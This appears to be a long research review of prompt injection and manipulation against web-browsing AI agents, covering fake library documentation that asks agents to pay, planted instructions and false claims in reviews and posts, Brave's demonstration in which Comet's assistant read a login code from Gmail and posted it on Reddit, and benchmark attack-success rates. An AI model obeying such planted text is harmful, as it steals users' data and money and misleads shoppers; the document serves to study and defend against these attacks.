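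The first used a site that posed as documentation for a Python library. According to Zscaler's post, the site was designed to convince agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error. It offered the same payment options to human developers.

Zscaler linked the site to a GitHub account with ten code repositories, each pointing to a site of this type. SC Media reports that other sites in the group carried requests for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses. Unit 42 had already included one of the ten, a supposed running blog, in its March report because the site was set up to make agents buy shoes. The operator had therefore been active for at least four months before Zscaler published its findings. Adding the two companies' case counts together would count this operator twice.

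There is little evidence that the campaign reached many agents. Zscaler shows the site at the top of the search results for the library's name, but the library is fake, so no genuine page competes for it. Few developers or agents would search for the library unless they had seen it elsewhere, such as in one of the repositories. The site also targeted more general searches about installing software, but Zscaler gives no ranking for those. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, so Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier attacks.

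The second campaign impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at an address that resembled the real one. It planted instructions meant to make AI systems treat the fake site as official and rank it first.

Zscaler tested 26 models against both sites. For the first site, it built an agent that could browse and pay, and ran it in an isolated environment with no real money and no spending limit. Four models made the payment: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the second site, the agent had to judge which pages were trustworthy.

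| Pages that the agent received | Models that accepted the fake DeBank site |
|---|---|
| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| The fake site and other pages, but not the real site | GPT-5.4 |
| The fake site and the real site | None |

Zscaler does not say how many times it tried each model, so four out of 26 is not a compliance rate. It also supplied the pages for the DeBank test, so that test does not show how often a search would return the fake site.

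The DeBank test suggests that search results can protect an agent when they include the real site, because models rejected the fake site when they could compare the two. A search for a famous company will usually return its real site. An agent has no such comparison when an attacker invents a product, as in the first campaign, and may have none when the real company is small or new.

### Separating fraud from promotion

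Unit 42 found a similar case in which a site posed as the official Indian site of a betting brand. An instruction planted at the bottom of the page presented the site as the only source to trust. Unit 42 classes the site as phishing but does not report that any AI system recommended it.

Most attempts to influence AI answers are less harmful than this, such as the promotional instructions Khodayari and colleagues found in their scan. Unit 42 rates pushing a phishing site into AI recommendations as high severity, and forcing favourable reviews of a business as medium.

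A page's wording may not reveal whether it belongs to a fraudster or an honest shop, because both can tell a model that their site is the best source. To tell them apart, a defender has to check evidence outside the text, such as who registered the domain and whether the brand's own site links to it. Both can distort an agent's answer, but someone estimating the risk of theft should exclude ordinary promotion, because the honest shop will deliver a coffee grinder, even if it is not the best one.

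### Fake shops in AI recommendations

A fraudulent site can also reach users through AI search without planted instructions. National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* describes sites that copy real British shops and take payment for goods that never arrive. According to data from Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, these sites get hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations.

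Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* reports that when Ask Silver asked ChatGPT for popular bags from the retailer Russell & Bromley, some of the links in the answer led to fake versions of the retailer's site. In Tom's Guide's *I got scammed out of $150 shopping via ChatGPT*, a journalist describes losing money this way. OpenAI replied that it knew of "a small number of potentially deceptive sites" in shopping results.

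These reports are better evidence of reach than anything Zscaler or Unit 42 published, because people did visit the sites. However, visitor counts do not show what share of recommendations were bad. The visitors were also people, who could notice something wrong before they paid, while an agent with permission to buy might not check.

National Trading Standards describes chatbots' recommendations of fake shops as the poisoning of AI models, but Retail Gazette describes the shops as sources in search results. A chatbot can find a fake shop through live search without any change to the model. If that happened here, removing the shops from the search index would stop the recommendations without retraining the model.

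### How often ordinary searches lead to malicious sites

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest comparison of AI and conventional search in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*. They ran 55,936 queries through six AI search systems and compared the links in the answers with the first page of results from Google and Bing. The queries came mainly from topics trending in the United States in July and August 2025 and related questions that Google suggested. Another 2,281 were controversial questions from Quora.

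They checked each domain with VirusTotal and counted it as malicious if at least two security vendors had flagged it.

| System | Malicious share of domains |
|---|---|
| Google | 0.23% |
| Perplexity | 0.23% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.25% |
| Gemini | 0.26% |
| ChatGPT | 0.32% |
| Copilot | 0.34% |
| Grok | 0.34% |
| Bing | 0.42% |

Every AI system either matched Google or fell between Google and Bing. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI systems produced malicious links more often than conventional search, but they found no such general gap with these queries. They conclude that AI search is no safer even though it shows fewer sources. However, the AI answers contained 4.3 links on average and the conventional results pages 10.3, so at similar rates a person would usually see fewer malicious links in a single answer than on a page of results.

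That advantage may not extend to the model, because it can read pages it does not cite. In Amani and colleagues' data, ChatGPT cited only about one in seven of its search results, and the cited pages came from more popular domains than the results as a whole. Zhang and colleagues counted only links users could see, so the pages they missed were probably less popular on average than the ones they counted. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions more often on less popular sites.

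The percentages also appear to count each domain once, however often a system cited it, so Wikipedia would count the same as a site that appeared in a single answer. The chance that any one link is malicious is probably lower than the table suggests, since systems cite popular harmless sites many times. But VirusTotal can miss new malicious sites, as Subramani and colleagues found with push ads.

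For each of the eight systems, the median cited domain was among the 4,000 most popular. But 37% of all the domains in the study appeared only in AI answers. An agent can therefore encounter a page that ranks too low for Google's first page.

A tenth of the malicious domains accounted for 59% of all appearances, and different systems often returned the same malicious domains for the same query. A search company that shared its list of these domains could therefore help its competitors protect their users too.

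### Searches that match a malicious page

*Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reported a much higher figure. In tests of seven AI search systems, 47% of responses were risky, meaning a malicious site appeared in the answer or its list of sources.

The difference comes mainly from the queries. Luo and colleagues took sites that security databases listed as malicious and checked them by hand. They had GPT-4o extract five keywords from each site, then used 100 of these keyword lists as queries. They also had the model turn each list into a natural question. The searches were therefore about subjects that malicious sites already covered, and their definition of harm included piracy, gambling and adult content as well as phishing and malware.

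The table shows how many of the 100 queries of each type produced a malicious site. "Cited" includes answers that also warned the user about the site.

| System | Keywords: cited | Keywords: only listed as a source | Question: cited | Question: only listed as a source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Search | 21 | 40 | 9 | 31 |
| Grok | 48 | 21 | 48 | 16 |
| Perplexity Pro | 35 | 8 | 33 | 8 |
| TextCortex | 40 | 11 | 31 | 13 |
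| Copilot | 26 | Not shown | 17 | Not shown |
| Doubao | 31 | 10 | 23 | 18 |
| Kimi | 36 | 10 | 46 | 14 |

When given keywords, ChatGPT's search returned malicious sites about as often as Grok's, but ChatGPT cited them in its answers less than half as often. Citing fewer malicious sites protects a person who follows links, but it may not protect an agent from planted instructions, which could affect the model before it decides what to cite.

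Asking ChatGPT about a malicious site directly made it more likely to cite the site. Luo and colleagues queried it with 53 addresses that it had previously only listed as sources, and in 34 cases it then cited the malicious site in its answer. An agent that opens a result to examine it may run a similar risk.

In a separate experiment, the researchers published documentation for a fictional cryptocurrency platform. All eight models they tried through Perplexity repeated its unsafe sample code, which would have sent a user's private key to the site's owner. As with Zscaler's fake library, no genuine page existed to contradict the documentation. *SafeSearch* (2025) also starts with an unreliable page already in the search results. It tested 17 models, and the worst gave unsafe answers in 90.5% of attacks in one setting.

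Zhang's and Luo's figures are therefore compatible. The rates of 0.23% to 0.34% are the better starting point for an agent that handles everyday questions. The true rate could be much higher for an agent that looks for free software or cryptocurrency services, where fraudsters compete for attention, but 47% is not an estimate of that rate. Neither group searched the pages for planted instructions, so both sets of figures describe sites that are dangerous to people.

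### Invented web addresses

A model can also supply a web address itself instead of searching. If the address is wrong and an attacker owns it, the agent goes to a hostile site.

Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a test in which researchers asked models from the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to the websites of 50 brands. The answers contained 97 different domains. The brands owned 64 of them, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses. Netcraft concludes that more than one user in three could end up on the wrong site, but the figures don't support this because they are counts of different domains, not of answers. The models may have given the correct address many times and each wrong one only once.

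The security company also found one case in a live product. Asked for the Wells Fargo login page, Perplexity put a phishing site first.

Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026, describes a much larger test. The title refers to registering domains that models invent. The team gave 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small models from 2025 and collected 2.1 million addresses. Of these, 37% did not exist and 0.61% were malicious. The team wrote the prompts to exploit known weaknesses in models, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

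Most of the invented addresses were also useless to an attacker. About half were missing pages on real domains, and another 39.5% were missing subdomains of real domains, which an outsider normally cannot create. Only 10.8% (about 87,630 addresses, or about 4% of everything the models produced) were on unregistered domains. Unit 42 reports about 250,000 unregistered domains, but 87,630 addresses cannot contain that many different domains. The larger figure may include domains that already had owners.

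Unit 42 describes six domains that its models produced and real attackers also chose. In five cases, someone registered the domain between 23 and 51 days after a model produced it. In the sixth, an attacker registered a fake address for a bank in the United Arab Emirates 11 months before a model produced it. The company sees this as confirmation of the threat. A simpler explanation is that fraudsters have always chosen addresses that sound like a brand's, and models produce the same ones. The cases do not show that the attackers used a model to choose the domains, or that a model sent anyone to them.

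Invented addresses seem to be much rarer when a chatbot searches the web. Amani and colleagues found that 1% to 2% of the links cited in real conversations and controlled tests were invented. An invented link is dangerous only if an attacker has registered the domain. An agent can avoid most of this risk by opening only addresses from the user, a search result or a page it has already read, although any of those can still lead to a hostile site.

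## Checking reviews, comments and listings

An agent will find a fake shop only if the shop appears in search results or a model happens to make up its address. An attacker who posts a review on a real shop's page avoids this problem because the shop already has a search ranking and visitors. Even an agent that visits only reputable sites will read the review.

The agent may also have good reason to read reviews and comments. It can find a good coffee grinder without reading any ads, but a user who asks which grinder lasts longest wants to know what owners say.

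### How much user-written text agents read

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) defines content as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. This includes posts, but also items such as a count of open bug reports, because users can change the number. The researchers labelled 20,744 visible items from 18 web domains and 13 desktop applications, and 41% of them were untrusted. They chose the pages themselves, so the share in ordinary browsing could be quite different.

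Deep-research agents run many searches and write a long report with sources. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, gave 176 questions to three open-source agents and found that between 17% and 23% of the addresses the agents retrieved were on platforms such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook. More than half of these were on Reddit. Among commercial products, Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from such platforms and OpenAI's Deep Research took 0.4%, although either may have read pages it did not cite. These shares are probably higher than for questions in general, because the questions covered topics where people often want advice from other users.

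The same pages also came up repeatedly. The questions covered 11 topics, and in at least ten of them, each open-source agent retrieved some user-written page for more than one question. One product comparison video appeared in the results for 11 questions. A single hostile comment could therefore reach many users who had asked different questions. But the risk depends on the topic. Questions about cancelling a subscription returned many of the same user-written pages, while questions about weight-loss supplements returned almost none.

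### Commands and false claims

A hostile post can harm an agent's user through a command or a false claim. A command is meant to make the agent do something the user did not ask for, such as sending private data to a stranger. A false claim might be that a grinder's motor fails within a month. If the agent believes the claim, it is still doing what the user asked, as it is when a hostile script changes a price. A person reading the same review might make the same mistake.

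Filters for prompt injection look for text that acts as an instruction, so they can miss a false review that contains none. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a test set for such filters, includes hostile text with and without instructions, and one of its examples without an instruction states the wrong price. Much other research has focused on commands. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) points out that every attack in two well-known benchmarks, BIPIA and AgentDojo, is a command. It also cites an experiment in which plain claims influenced models more than commands did when the sources were the same.

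False claims are hard to recognise from their wording. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tried three detectors that measure how predictable a text is. The detectors scored between 0.62 and 0.68, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The planted promotions were also more fluent than genuine posts, so a filter that removed odd-sounding text would have discarded real users' advice and kept the promotions.

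Platforms have better evidence about reviews than agents do. *Voluntary Servitude* cites earlier work on Yelp, which found that reviewers' behaviour identifies suspicious reviews much better than their language does. A platform can see that several accounts reviewed the same products within a few days of each other, which an agent that reads one product page usually can't.

### Brave's demonstration against Comet

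The best-known example of a command in a user's post is an August 2025 demonstration by Brave, whose browser competes with Perplexity's Comet. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe asking Comet's assistant to summarise a Reddit post that had an instruction planted in one of its comments. The assistant looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail, and posted the address and the code in a reply to the comment. The attacker could then have taken over the Perplexity account.

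The same-origin policy would have stopped a script on Reddit's page from reading Gmail, but it did not stop the assistant, which opened Gmail in a browser where the user was already logged in. The attacker did not need a server to collect the stolen data because the assistant posted it on Reddit.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity made a first fix two days later, but Brave tested it the next day and found it incomplete. The flaw seemed to be gone on 13 August, and Brave published its findings a week later. Brave then added in an update that further tests had shown Perplexity still had not fully fixed the problem, and that it had reported the flaw again.

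Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (October 2025) described another flaw in Comet and one in Fellou, a different AI browser. The software developer Simon Willison noted in his commentary of the same title that it was unclear whether either company had fixed its flaw. According to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a page on Sahib's own website, OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its Atlas browser. Those recommendations included keeping page text separate from the user's request and asking the user before any sensitive action.

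Brave showed that the attack was possible but did not report that anyone had used it against real users. Perplexity knew the exact attack and still needed more than one attempt to fix the flaw, so a vendor's announcement of such a fix is weak evidence until someone has tested the new version.

### Testing agents with commands in posts

In early tests of web agents, researchers often gave the attacker control of a whole page. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) limited the attacker to what an ordinary user can do. It tested agents on working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The attacker could write posts, comments and bug reports, but could not change the page's layout or anyone else's comments.

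Depending on the agent, agents started to follow the planted instruction in 16% to 86% of trials, but they achieved the attacker's goal in at most 17%. Many of the goals took several steps, and the agents of the time often failed partway. In the published version of the paper, Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". This protection would disappear as agents got better at long tasks, unless they also got better at refusing planted instructions.

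In December 2025, *ceLLMate* argued that WASP's fixed attack texts no longer test defences hard enough, because newer models have learned to resist them. Results from 2026 only partly support this. In February, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* reran WASP with a basic agent and several models, and found that attacks often succeeded, especially on the copy of Reddit. In October, Seip, Markovinović and Hein adapted 42 of WASP's tasks for agents that work from screenshots. The attacks succeeded in two tasks with one model and three with another.

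| Test | Where the attacker's text appeared | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Evtimov and colleagues, April 2025 | Posts, comments and bug reports | 0–17% |
| *Optimizing Agent Planning*, February 2026 | Copy of Reddit | 36–61% |
| *Optimizing Agent Planning*, February 2026 | Copy of GitLab | 15–29% |
| Wang and colleagues, June 2026 | Reviews, ratings and listings in a mock shop | 42–69% |
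| Seip and colleagues, October 2026 | WASP tasks, adapted | 5–7% |
| Seip and colleagues, October 2026 | Posts, shared files and chats, with the harmful step presented as part of the task | 38–46% |

The last two rows come from the same models and the same basic agent, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to the software. In the adapted WASP tasks, the user wanted something simple, such as a comment on a post, and the attacker wanted something unrelated. In the other set, the planted text claimed that a harmful step was necessary for what the user had asked. (The rates for one of the two models count a task as lost if any of three attempts failed, so they are higher than the rate for a single attempt.)

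Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in OneStopMarket, the mock shop. Agents bought the product promoted by the planted text in 71% to 79% of runs when it was the kind the user wanted, and in about 30% when it was another kind. When the attacker wanted something other than a purchase, the attack succeeded in 28% of runs with one agent and 6% with the other. Reviews are about the product, so an attacker can easily write one that fits the shopper's task.

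Users might not notice these attacks, since those aimed at the user succeeded in about half of the runs but disrupted the user's task in fewer than one in five. When the researchers paired a hostile review with a star rating that contradicted it, the success rate fell from 56% to 19% with GPT-5 but stayed at 86% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even GPT-5's sensitivity to the mismatch offers limited protection, because a reviewer can choose a rating that matches the text.

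Newer models may do better. Seip, Markovinović and Hein tested two Claude models on ten attacks they considered hard, with Anthropic's standard safeguards on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed the users' tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times because of an email from an impersonator rather than a public post. Ten attacks are too few for a reliable rate. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, which tests tasks such as managing email and professional networking, the share of tasks diverted ranged from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

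### Testing agents with false claims

In another set of 78 tasks, Seip and colleagues replaced a detail that the agent needed, such as a colleague's username or the address of a software project, with the attacker's version. The attacker's version appeared in forum posts, bug reports and emails. The attacks succeeded in 38% of tasks with one model and 44% with the other, several times the rates for the adapted WASP attacks. A rule that accepts only a username or a web address from an untrusted page would not stop these attacks, because the attacker's version has the correct form.

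The researchers' own defence checks such details against a source the attacker can't edit, like the user's contact list. It stopped every attack in their tests, but they acknowledge that some claims have no independent source. If a user asks for a laptop with a particular feature, the seller's description may be the only evidence that a laptop has it.

False recommendations can work the same way. Zhang and colleagues intercepted the search results of the three open-source research agents and added a sentence praising an invented business or product to one user-written page per topic. They posted nothing on the real web. The agents retrieved the altered page for 57% to 76% of questions. When they did, the invented name appeared in 38% to 51% of their reports.

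Some topics were much harder to influence. Among reports whose agent had seen the text, 45% to 100% included invented roadside assistance services, but at most 30% included invented cryptocurrency investments. The researchers suspect that models are more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, so current products may be harder to influence. The experiment also assumed that no moderator removed the text.

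Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, tested 12 models on a stored set of web pages, including user posts and other content, in which they had turned real products into fake ones. Changing one page made a model recommend the fake product up to 27% of the time, and changing all of the top three raised the maximum to 73.8%. Models were easier to fool about unfamiliar products. Asking the models to reason first did not help, and they often invented signs of popularity to justify the recommendation.

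Sellers can also mislead agents through pictures and ratings. Wang and colleagues added false promotional claims to the picture of one pack size of a soft drink, without changing the rest of the listing. Agents then chose that pack 77% of the time, up from 10%. That fell to 23% when the page also showed ratings and the pack had a low one. The experiment was small and used a single product, but *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites a larger study in which ratings, prices and short persuasive texts predictably shifted shopping agents' choices.

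### How many fake reviews platforms remove

Platforms remove fake reviews by the million. Samantaray (2026) reports in *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* that Google blocked or removed more than 292 million reviews in 2025 and published more than a billion. If the two figures do not overlap, Google rejected roughly one review in five. The 292 million figure covers every kind of rule-breaking, so not all of those reviews were fake. Google also removed more than 13 million fake business profiles. A fake profile could mislead an agent looking for a local plumber even if it had no reviews.

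Amazon's *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience* reports that the company blocked "hundreds of millions" of suspected fake reviews in 2025. Trustpilot removed 7.8 million that year, according to BriefGlance's *Trustpilot Expands AI-Driven Review Tools to Boost Brand Visibility*. Its 2024 total was 4.5 million, or 7.4% of all reviews submitted (UKTN, 2025). NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024* reports that 2.7 million of the 31.1 million reviews submitted to Tripadvisor that year were fake.

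Like Google's figures on rejected ads, these totals count only what the platforms caught. The British consumer organisation Which? bought reviews from a broker for a fake business, and they appeared on Google despite the company's checks and, more slowly, on Trustpilot. A rising total can mean more fraud or better detection, and Trustpilot's total rose in 2024 after it had introduced new AI tools for finding fakes.

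The platforms also do not report how long the removed reviews stayed online or how often people read them, and the totals do not separately count reviews that contained instructions for AI systems.

Most of the known fake reviews on Tripadvisor were positive. Tripadvisor (2025) attributes 54% of them to owners, employees and others connected with a business who wanted to raise its ranking. They probably wrote for human readers, but an agent that compares hotels by their reviews would be misled too.

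Fake reviews can also reach agents indirectly. Amazon uses generative AI to summarise customers' opinions on its product pages. If enough fake reviews get past Amazon's checks, they could influence these summaries. An agent that ignored individual reviews but trusted the shop's own text would then still take in the false claims. Under Seip and colleagues' definition, such a summary is user-generated, although AI writes it.

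### Why the count of planted comments is so low

No one seems to have published a count of planted instructions on any large review site, social network or job board. The closest figures come from Khodayari and colleagues, whose combined data include 48 texts on 23 hosts that promote a job candidate to automated hiring systems, and 502 texts on 85 hosts that demand a favourable review. Some employers also plant instructions in application forms to catch applicants who use AI, so an agent that applies for jobs may encounter instructions from both applicants and employers.

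In one archive scan, user comments held only 1.8% of the planted instructions. But the archive leaves out most social media posts, many of which are behind logins, so this doesn't show that comments are a minor channel.

The users' share of planted instructions, 1.8%, also depends on how many instructions everyone else planted. If an operator adds a line to 1,000 pages, the users' share falls even if the number of user comments stays the same. Leaving out the instructions in HTTP headers, which many agents never receive, would raise the share to 3.3%. Because the researchers searched for commands, their count would also miss a false review that contains none.

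The archive is also a poor guide to what agents read. Reddit blocks simple automated requests for its pages, but the research agents that Zhang and colleagues tested still received short extracts from Reddit through a search service. In an extract of about 25 words, one added sentence can make up much of what the agent reads. After the researchers released a draft of their paper, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements reported that people were already posting material to manipulate AI answers, and changed how they moderate. Scanning the archive for known commands would probably have missed those posts.

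A crawler or search assistant without an account can't directly read hostile text in a private group, but a browser agent can if its user is a member.

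## Measuring how often agents act on planted text

Published rates at which models follow planted instructions in their input range from 0% to 97%, mainly because the tests differed. Researchers used either instructions found on real sites or ones they wrote themselves, allowed either one attempt or 200, and tested either a model alone or a complete agent with its safeguards.

### Instructions from real sites

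Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models follow the instructions found in their scan. They removed duplicates, drew 100 texts at random, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials, and the researchers checked every output by hand. Models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

| Models | Trials | Followed the instruction | Gave no usable output | Pointed out the instruction |
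|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium, open | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 14.2% | 20.7% |
| Large, open | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Closed, such as GPT | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 3.9% | 25.1% |

The format in which models received the page affected compliance more than model size did. Models followed the planted instructions in 3.9% of trials with plain text, 1.1% with HTML, 1.1% with a structured snapshot of the page, and 0.2% with the server's raw response, including its headers. Khodayari and colleagues explain that HTML contains signs that an instruction is hidden from human visitors. Converting the page to plain text removes those signs, so the instruction looks like part of the article.

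Long inputs also made some models fail to give usable output, which happened in 25.8% of trials with raw responses and 20.3% with HTML, compared with 0.7% with plain text. The researchers therefore warn against reading the low compliance rates as resistance. However, the failures explain little of the gap between formats, since excluding them raises the rate only from 0.2% to about 0.3% for raw responses and from 1.1% to about 1.4% for HTML. Some distortion remains because small models were the most likely both to comply and to fail on long pages.

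The average across four representations poorly predicts how often an agent that uses only one will comply. Closed models complied in 0.6% of all trials, but on plain text, closed, medium and large models complied in 2.4% to 3.4% of trials, and small models in 8.0%. A company that monitors prices on millions of pages has good reason to use a small model and plain text because both are cheap, so the most vulnerable combination may be common among crawlers.

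In six trials, a model recognised the planted instruction and followed it anyway. In one trial, for example, the model switched to German, and in others it gave the requested output along with a warning about the page. So a warning in an agent's answer does not prove that the agent ignored the instruction.

The sample weighted each distinct text equally, whether it appeared on one page or a thousand, so the 1.6% is a rate for distinct texts. The rate for the texts an agent encounters could be higher or lower. An instruction found only in a header would be missing from the plain-text version of its page. If the sample included any of these, the plain-text rate is slightly too low for instructions that do reach the model.

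### Purpose-built attacks in a mock shop

Wang and colleagues tested complete agents in the OneStopMarket mock shop, using their StakeBench benchmark. They ran each combination of 13 planted-text attacks and 12 product categories three times, so each rate below comes from 468 runs.

| Agent software | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | 41.7% | 68.6% |
| BrowserUse | 53.0% | 53.8% |

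Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised NanoBrowser's compliance rate by 27 percentage points but hardly changed BrowserUse's. A model's compliance rate in one agent may therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves in another.

Even the lowest of these rates is about 26 times the 1.6% for texts from real sites. The StakeBench attacks were written for this shop and often fitted what the user wanted to buy. Wang and colleagues also wrote many more attacks than they used, tried them on two other models, and kept those that were plausible, distinct and easy to score. This selection may have favoured attacks that work, so the rates reflect a capable attacker's better attempts.

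The researchers grouped their results by victim instead of by channel. Attacks meant to harm sellers succeeded in 60% of runs with NanoBrowser and 57% with BrowserUse, while attacks meant to harm the user succeeded in about half.

GPT-5 labeled each attack as successful or not, and its labels matched those of human reviewers about 91% of the time. That is accurate enough to measure success rates near 50%, but it would not be for a rate near 1%, because wrong labels could outnumber real successes. This is why Khodayari and colleagues needed their manual checks.

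### Comparing ads with other parts of a page

*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared several channels in the same test. It ran eight models 100 times each on simulated versions of nine sites, including Walmart, GitHub and YouTube, for 7,200 runs in total. A program then checked whether the agent had made the harmful change, such as sending an unauthorised message.

Attacks succeeded in 20.4% of runs on average. This average includes attacks that added text to the user's own request, which someone who controls only web content cannot do, so the separate rates are more useful.

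| Model | Ordinary page text | Pop-up | Notice beside the task | Ad | User's own request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.9% | 42.3% | 39.3% | 29.3% | 56.6% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 29.6% | 37.9% | 37.4% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.8% | 14.0% | 24.5% | 8.3% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 6.3% | 18.6% | 13.2% | 14.1% | 23.6% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 15.4% | 8.4% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.0% | 8.0% | 9.1% | 1.7% | 35.5% |
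| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.2% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 39.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32.5% |
| All eight | 15.9% | 17.1% | 17.8% | 13.9% | 31.5% |

Attacks through ads succeeded slightly less often than those through other web channels, but success depended much more on the model than on the channel. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had overall attack success rates of 9.7% and 15.2%, and nearly all of the successes came from text in the user's request. Those successes show that both models could carry out the harmful tasks, so lack of skill does not explain their low rates on web content.

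Recent models can still be vulnerable. GLM-5V-Turbo, from 2026, was about as vulnerable as GPT-4o, from 2024. A rate of 0.0% also doesn't prove that a model is immune. Each model had 900 runs, or 180 for each kind of attack if Huang and colleagues divided them evenly. No successful attacks in 180 runs would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%.

Agents clicked a button or link in a hostile ad in 34.6% of runs but completed the attacker's task in only 13.9%. Counting only clicks, as AdInject did, can therefore make completed attacks look much more common than they are. As in AdInject, no ad had to pass a review or win an auction.

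The title refers to attack software that chooses and revises its attacks according to how earlier ones turned out. It raised the average success rate from 15.2%, for attacks chosen at random, to 20.4%. The rate for GPT-4o rose much more, from 25.4% to 41.2%. The gain for Qwen3-VL may have been chance. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 14.6% of that model's runs, compared with 11.6% for random ones, but two repeats of the adaptive test gave 12.1% and 11.0%. A difference of two or three points between models in this study is therefore weak evidence that one is easier to attack.

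### Figures from model developers

Developers often publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, but the amount of detail varies widely. The technology news site VentureBeat compared several of these cards in 2026. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 covered four settings, including browsers, and gave results for different numbers of attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave one score, for known attacks arriving through connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google had published no injection figures for its Gemini 3 models.

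The rates below come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests or from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder reported those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the figures for the three versions of GPT-5.6.

| Model | Test | Basis of the rate | Attacks that succeeded |
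|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
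| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Average across test environments | 2.9–3.8% |

The browser result for Opus 5 is the most relevant to web agents, and it is a large improvement if it holds up elsewhere. But the test had only 129 scenarios, so the true rate for scenarios of that kind could still be as high as 2.3%. Anthropic also ran the test in its own software, so another company's agent built on the same model might do worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures in alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and the same is true of tests with planted text.

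OpenAI's rates cover emails, files, code repositories and tool results as well as web pages, so they are not specific to browsing. TechRepublic adds that the rates measure successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a real breach.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, far below its rate for indirect ones. In the two academic benchmarks, direct attacks succeeded more often than indirect ones, at 31.5% overall in the test by Huang and colleagues and 77% to 92% in StakeBench. These results don't conflict, because the tests define direct attacks differently. In OpenAI's tests, a direct attack comes from a user who tries to override instructions that rank above the user's. In the academic tests, the attacker's text is part of the user's request, which an agent is normally supposed to obey. The direct-attack rates are therefore weak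 evidence of how often agents act on planted web content.

All these figures are for older models and should not be treated as results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The card for Fable 5.2 has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to the table of contents in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a result for the model without those safeguards should apply to both.

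### One attempt or many

An attacker who can revise a text and try again is more likely to succeed eventually than one who has a single attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

On the graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker's chance of at least one success would reach 86% after ten attempts, but Anthropic measured 78.6% after 200. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed nearly every time in others. A formula that assumes independent attempts with equal chances therefore cannot convert a single-attempt rate into a many-attempt rate.

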